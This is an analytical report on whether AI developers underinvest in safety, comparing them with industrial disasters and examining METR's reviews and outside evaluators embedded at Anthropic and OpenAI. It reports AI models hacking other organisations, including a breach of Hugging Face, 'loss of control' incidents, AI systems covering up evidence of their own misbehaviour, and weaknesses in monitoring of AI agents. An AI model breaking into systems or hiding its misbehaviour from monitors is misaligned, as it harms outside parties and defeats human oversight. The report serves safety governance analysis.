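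Amodei argues that commercial pressure can also favour safety. In September, he acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes how he tries to start a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. This would give skilled researchers some of the power that Perrow saw in airline passengers.

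Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI later made the same promise. OpenAI had reasons besides Anthropic's example, because its models had hacked other organisations. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither company has given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

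### What METR found

METR's reviews are more informative than the spending figures because they assess whether Anthropic's precautions work. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. METR concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI that does AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

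In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

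If METR is right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that Anthropic spends enough on prevention. The protection from the models' limited capability is also shrinking. In a separate study, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself.

METR's reviews cannot show why the monitoring was weak. Anthropic might have refused to pay for better monitoring, assigned its best engineers to the next model instead, or found that nobody knew how to build anything better. Investigators at Texas City could answer this kind of question because they had the budget requests and the managers' replies, but they obtained them only after 15 people had died. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a list of the safety projects its staff requested and its managers rejected.

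## Whether the findings carry over to AI developers

Without access to AI companies' internal records, two groups of researchers argued in 2026 by analogy with disasters that others had already investigated.

### Four mechanisms from three accidents

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies may be prone to drift towards failure no matter how capable their models become. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, show them at work in three accidents, and look for them in AI companies.

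| Mechanism | Older case | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | *Challenger*: people urging caution had to prove the launch was unsafe | Staff treat tests that might delay a release as obstacles |
| False assurance from past success | *Challenger*: each safe return made the next approval easier | Each release without a catastrophe counts as evidence for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island: operators handled small faults informally, so nobody with authority learned of them | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
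| Weak independent oversight | 737 MAX: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

They think AI companies are in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because the companies are young, their systems are harder to inspect, and all four mechanisms operate at once.

All three cases ended in disaster, so they have the weakness that Perrow saw in accident investigations. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to an accident. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in all five of the industries it covered. But if normalised deviance is that common in hazardous industries and most plants never have a disaster, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is likely.

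The evidence from AI companies does not settle whether deviance is becoming normal there. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but this would also happen at a company that was learning under difficult conditions. One suggested way to tell the difference is to look at what prompts the policy changes and how they alter the rules. If a company is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety and make the rules clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, they should follow moves by competitors and loosen the rules.

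Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026 and gave competition as a reason, which fits the second pattern. Its pause in training that summer, after Claude had hacked three organisations, looks more like learning. Researchers would need to study many more changes, at several companies, to see which pattern is more common.

Barkett and colleagues also admit that it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign at all, whereas an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring. They add that AI companies have thought much more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing had at a similar stage. They argue that awareness of risk isn't enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

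### Six lessons and a warning about culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on a wider range of disasters and list six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned: organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush all the time, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame.

Their example of discouraging bad news is close to the short-termism argument. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. A weaker example is the submarine *Scorpion*, which sank after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its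 overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The Navy never established for certain why it sank.

One of their AI cases resembles BP's use of injury rates. Developers built a model to identify the patients who most needed extra care, and used each patient's past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had less spent on them for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that this measure would cause it.

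Kroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with harms that are already happening, like this one, and reject the focus on hypothetical future disasters. These harms are serious, and they happen often enough for researchers to count them and companies to correct them. But they are a poor guide to how a company would treat the risk of a rare catastrophe, for the same reason that worker injuries are a poor guide to explosions.

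For a company that wants to improve, the most useful point Kroll and colleagues make is Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but Kroll and colleagues argue that the decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. They make the same point about official critics. In experiments, people told to play devil's advocate had little effect on a group when the others knew they were playing a part.

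Little research has tested whether the documents that AI developers publish about their models make anyone safer. Leveson's method of tracing hazards through a whole organisation has worked in other industries, but Kroll and colleagues don't know how well it suits systems that learn from examples instead of following a written specification. They also warn that people may mistake a system that passes such an analysis for a safe one.

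### Where the conditions match

A new AI model brings in revenue within weeks of its release, while any catastrophe is uncertain and may be years away. This fits the short-termism argument, which requires gains to come well before losses, but the fit is imperfect because some harm has come quickly. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI had finished testing them. Quick harm is easier to learn from, so AI companies may correct this kind of mistake faster than refinery operators notice corrosion.

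People outside an AI developer would bear most of the harm from an accident, which is a condition for Perrow's theory of power to apply. For example, the harm OpenAI caused Hugging Face did not depend on Hugging Face being a customer.

No company could pay for the worst possible AI accident, so even the richest AI companies are judgment-proof. If an accident did $10 trillion of harm, the owners of a developer worth $2 trillion would bear only a fifth of the cost. Compulsory insurance is a usual remedy, but insurers may be unwilling to cover AI risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies.

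### Where they differ

The departing-manager model mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic's founders, who have voting control and expect to stay. But drift doesn't depend on anyone leaving, and voting control also means nobody can easily remove a founder who takes too many risks. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early signs that the nonprofit is not providing as much oversight as intended and may lack the staff and access to provide it, though much of the relevant information is not public.

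Rivalry makes neglect of safety more likely, even when managers are not focused on quarterly profits. Suppose two companies each have an even chance of winning a lead worth $100bn. If one spends three extra months on testing and its chance falls to 10%, the delay costs it $40bn on average. If both spend the three months, their chances stay even. A founder who expects to run the company for thirty years has the same problem, and may have even more reason to rush, because an early lead is worth more to them. Deferring managers' pay would therefore do little to prevent this neglect, while a rule that delayed both companies could cost each of them much less than delaying alone.

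AI companies also lack accident statistics, which makes it harder for them to learn and for outsiders to criticise them. Fifty refineries can pool their records, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they replace those models every few months. Some counts of near misses are starting to appear. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such counts are hard to interpret while companies decide what to disclose, because the company that discloses the most may look the most dangerous. AI companies at least have no injury rate to mislead them, as BP did. But benchmark scores could mislead them in the same way, and Kroll and colleagues think developers already treat these scores as proof of safety.

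Some safety work improves the product, which should lead companies to do more of it. A customer who asks an AI agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to delete the backups, so training models to follow instructions also helps to sell them. Costly shutdowns gave the owners of nuclear plants a similar reason to do maintenance. Companies don't have this incentive for safety work that doesn't improve the product. For example, customers gain little from better monitoring of models that a company uses internally, and may never notice if it is missing. A company could spend heavily on what it calls safety and still neglect such monitoring.

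AI companies' leaders would be among the victims of the worst outcomes. Perrow thought that elites who live close to a danger take more care, so these leaders should be more cautious than BP's executives in London. But the effect may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 1 in 1,000. It would be worth $1m to a leader who values their own life at $1bn, but $8 trillion to the world's 8 billion people if they value their lives at an average of $1m each. Leaders presumably care about other people too, but fear for their own lives gives them only a tiny part of the incentive they ought to have. A leader who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may also think that holding back would hardly make anyone safer.

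Rivalry between AI companies and the harm accidents could do to outsiders are stronger reasons to expect too little prevention than managers' impatience. Remedies that only get managers to plan further ahead would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Safety staff who can stop a release

Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report separately from the people responsible for releases, and that those people be unable to overrule a safety decision to delay a model. They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing. Hopkins proposed something similar for oil companies, and NASA's safety offices were less independent because the programmes they checked controlled their funds. Owning shares could also compromise safety staff's independence. Anthropic thinks outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, and safety employees paid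 partly in shares wouldn't meet that standard.

Kroll and colleagues discuss at length a version of this arrangement that technology companies already use to keep their websites running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. A service with a 99.9% uptime target can be down for about 43 minutes in a thirty-day month. If it uses up that allowance, new features may have to wait. Senior managers can usually overrule the engineers, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

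This shows that fast-moving software companies can agree to slow down. But a website's failures are frequent, easy to measure and bad for business, whereas nobody can measure how much of a yearly allowance of catastrophic risk a new AI model has used up. Kroll and colleagues also say the method depends on leaders committing to it.

### Investigating incidents

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes independently of both the aviation regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues want an equivalent for AI, as well as a scheme like aviation's that lets staff report problems anonymously and without blame. They want small incidents investigated because, after a large enough AI failure, recovery might be impossible or investigators might be unable to work out what had happened.

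The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how far AI is from that standard. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two people from METR and one from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones is not a neutral source, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Even so, the contrast with Texas City is large, since investigators there could trace decisions back more than a decade.

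In July 2026 METR published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident automatically trigger a new review by auditors. Either plan would work better if the law required companies to cooperate, because a company that lets investigators in voluntarily can also limit their visit.

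AI investigators face a difficulty that refinery investigators do not, because the equipment they are examining may hide evidence. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their monitoring tools against this.

### Assessors inside the companies

When Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. OpenAI followed, but the two companies' arrangements turned out quite differently:

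| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Time | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Much the same as Anthropic's own risk team, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Models, data and documents that OpenAI agrees for each assessment |
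| Conversations with staff | Staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Control over reports | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The details of Anthropic's arrangement with METR come from Anthropic's announcement and from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. However, SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

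thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which don't allow OpenAI to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo would therefore find it hard to quote an engineer who said privately that a manager had ignored a warning, the kind of evidence that mattered most at Texas City.

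Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read staff messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

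Redactions have already limited what outsiders can learn. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which METR was allowed to disclose. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. He described the assessment as separate from the new arrangement for evaluators, so the new terms may prove better in practice.

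McCandlish's argument is reasonable, and it shows why rivalry makes inspection harder. A report on why an AI company is improving its models so quickly may help its rivals speed up, whereas a report on a refinery's corroded pipes helps other refineries become safer.

The comparison with banks also leaves out that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, although it can publish its conclusions, while much of what a bank examiner finds stays secret. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the terms came out that METR was too small, that some of its staff had close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, similarly thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's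 documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

METR is more financially independent. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August it announced about $71m in new commitments over six months. Small teams can also find problems. In 2026 METR tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, with one person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. Each test took three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities.

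A more basic limit is what the companies have asked the assessors to examine. At OpenAI, Apollo is checking whether the models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this, Transluce is reviewing the alignment tests, and METR is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. None of this work covers whether managers spend enough on precautions. METR's role at Anthropic is broader and includes the company's safety practices.

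Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole organisation, including how it divides its computing power and makes decisions about safety. They would give auditors more access to governance records and staff interviews when an audit is meant to provide more assurance. Auditors with that access could ask which precautions safety staff had requested and which requests managers had refused. Several members of the group work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain influence from such a system.
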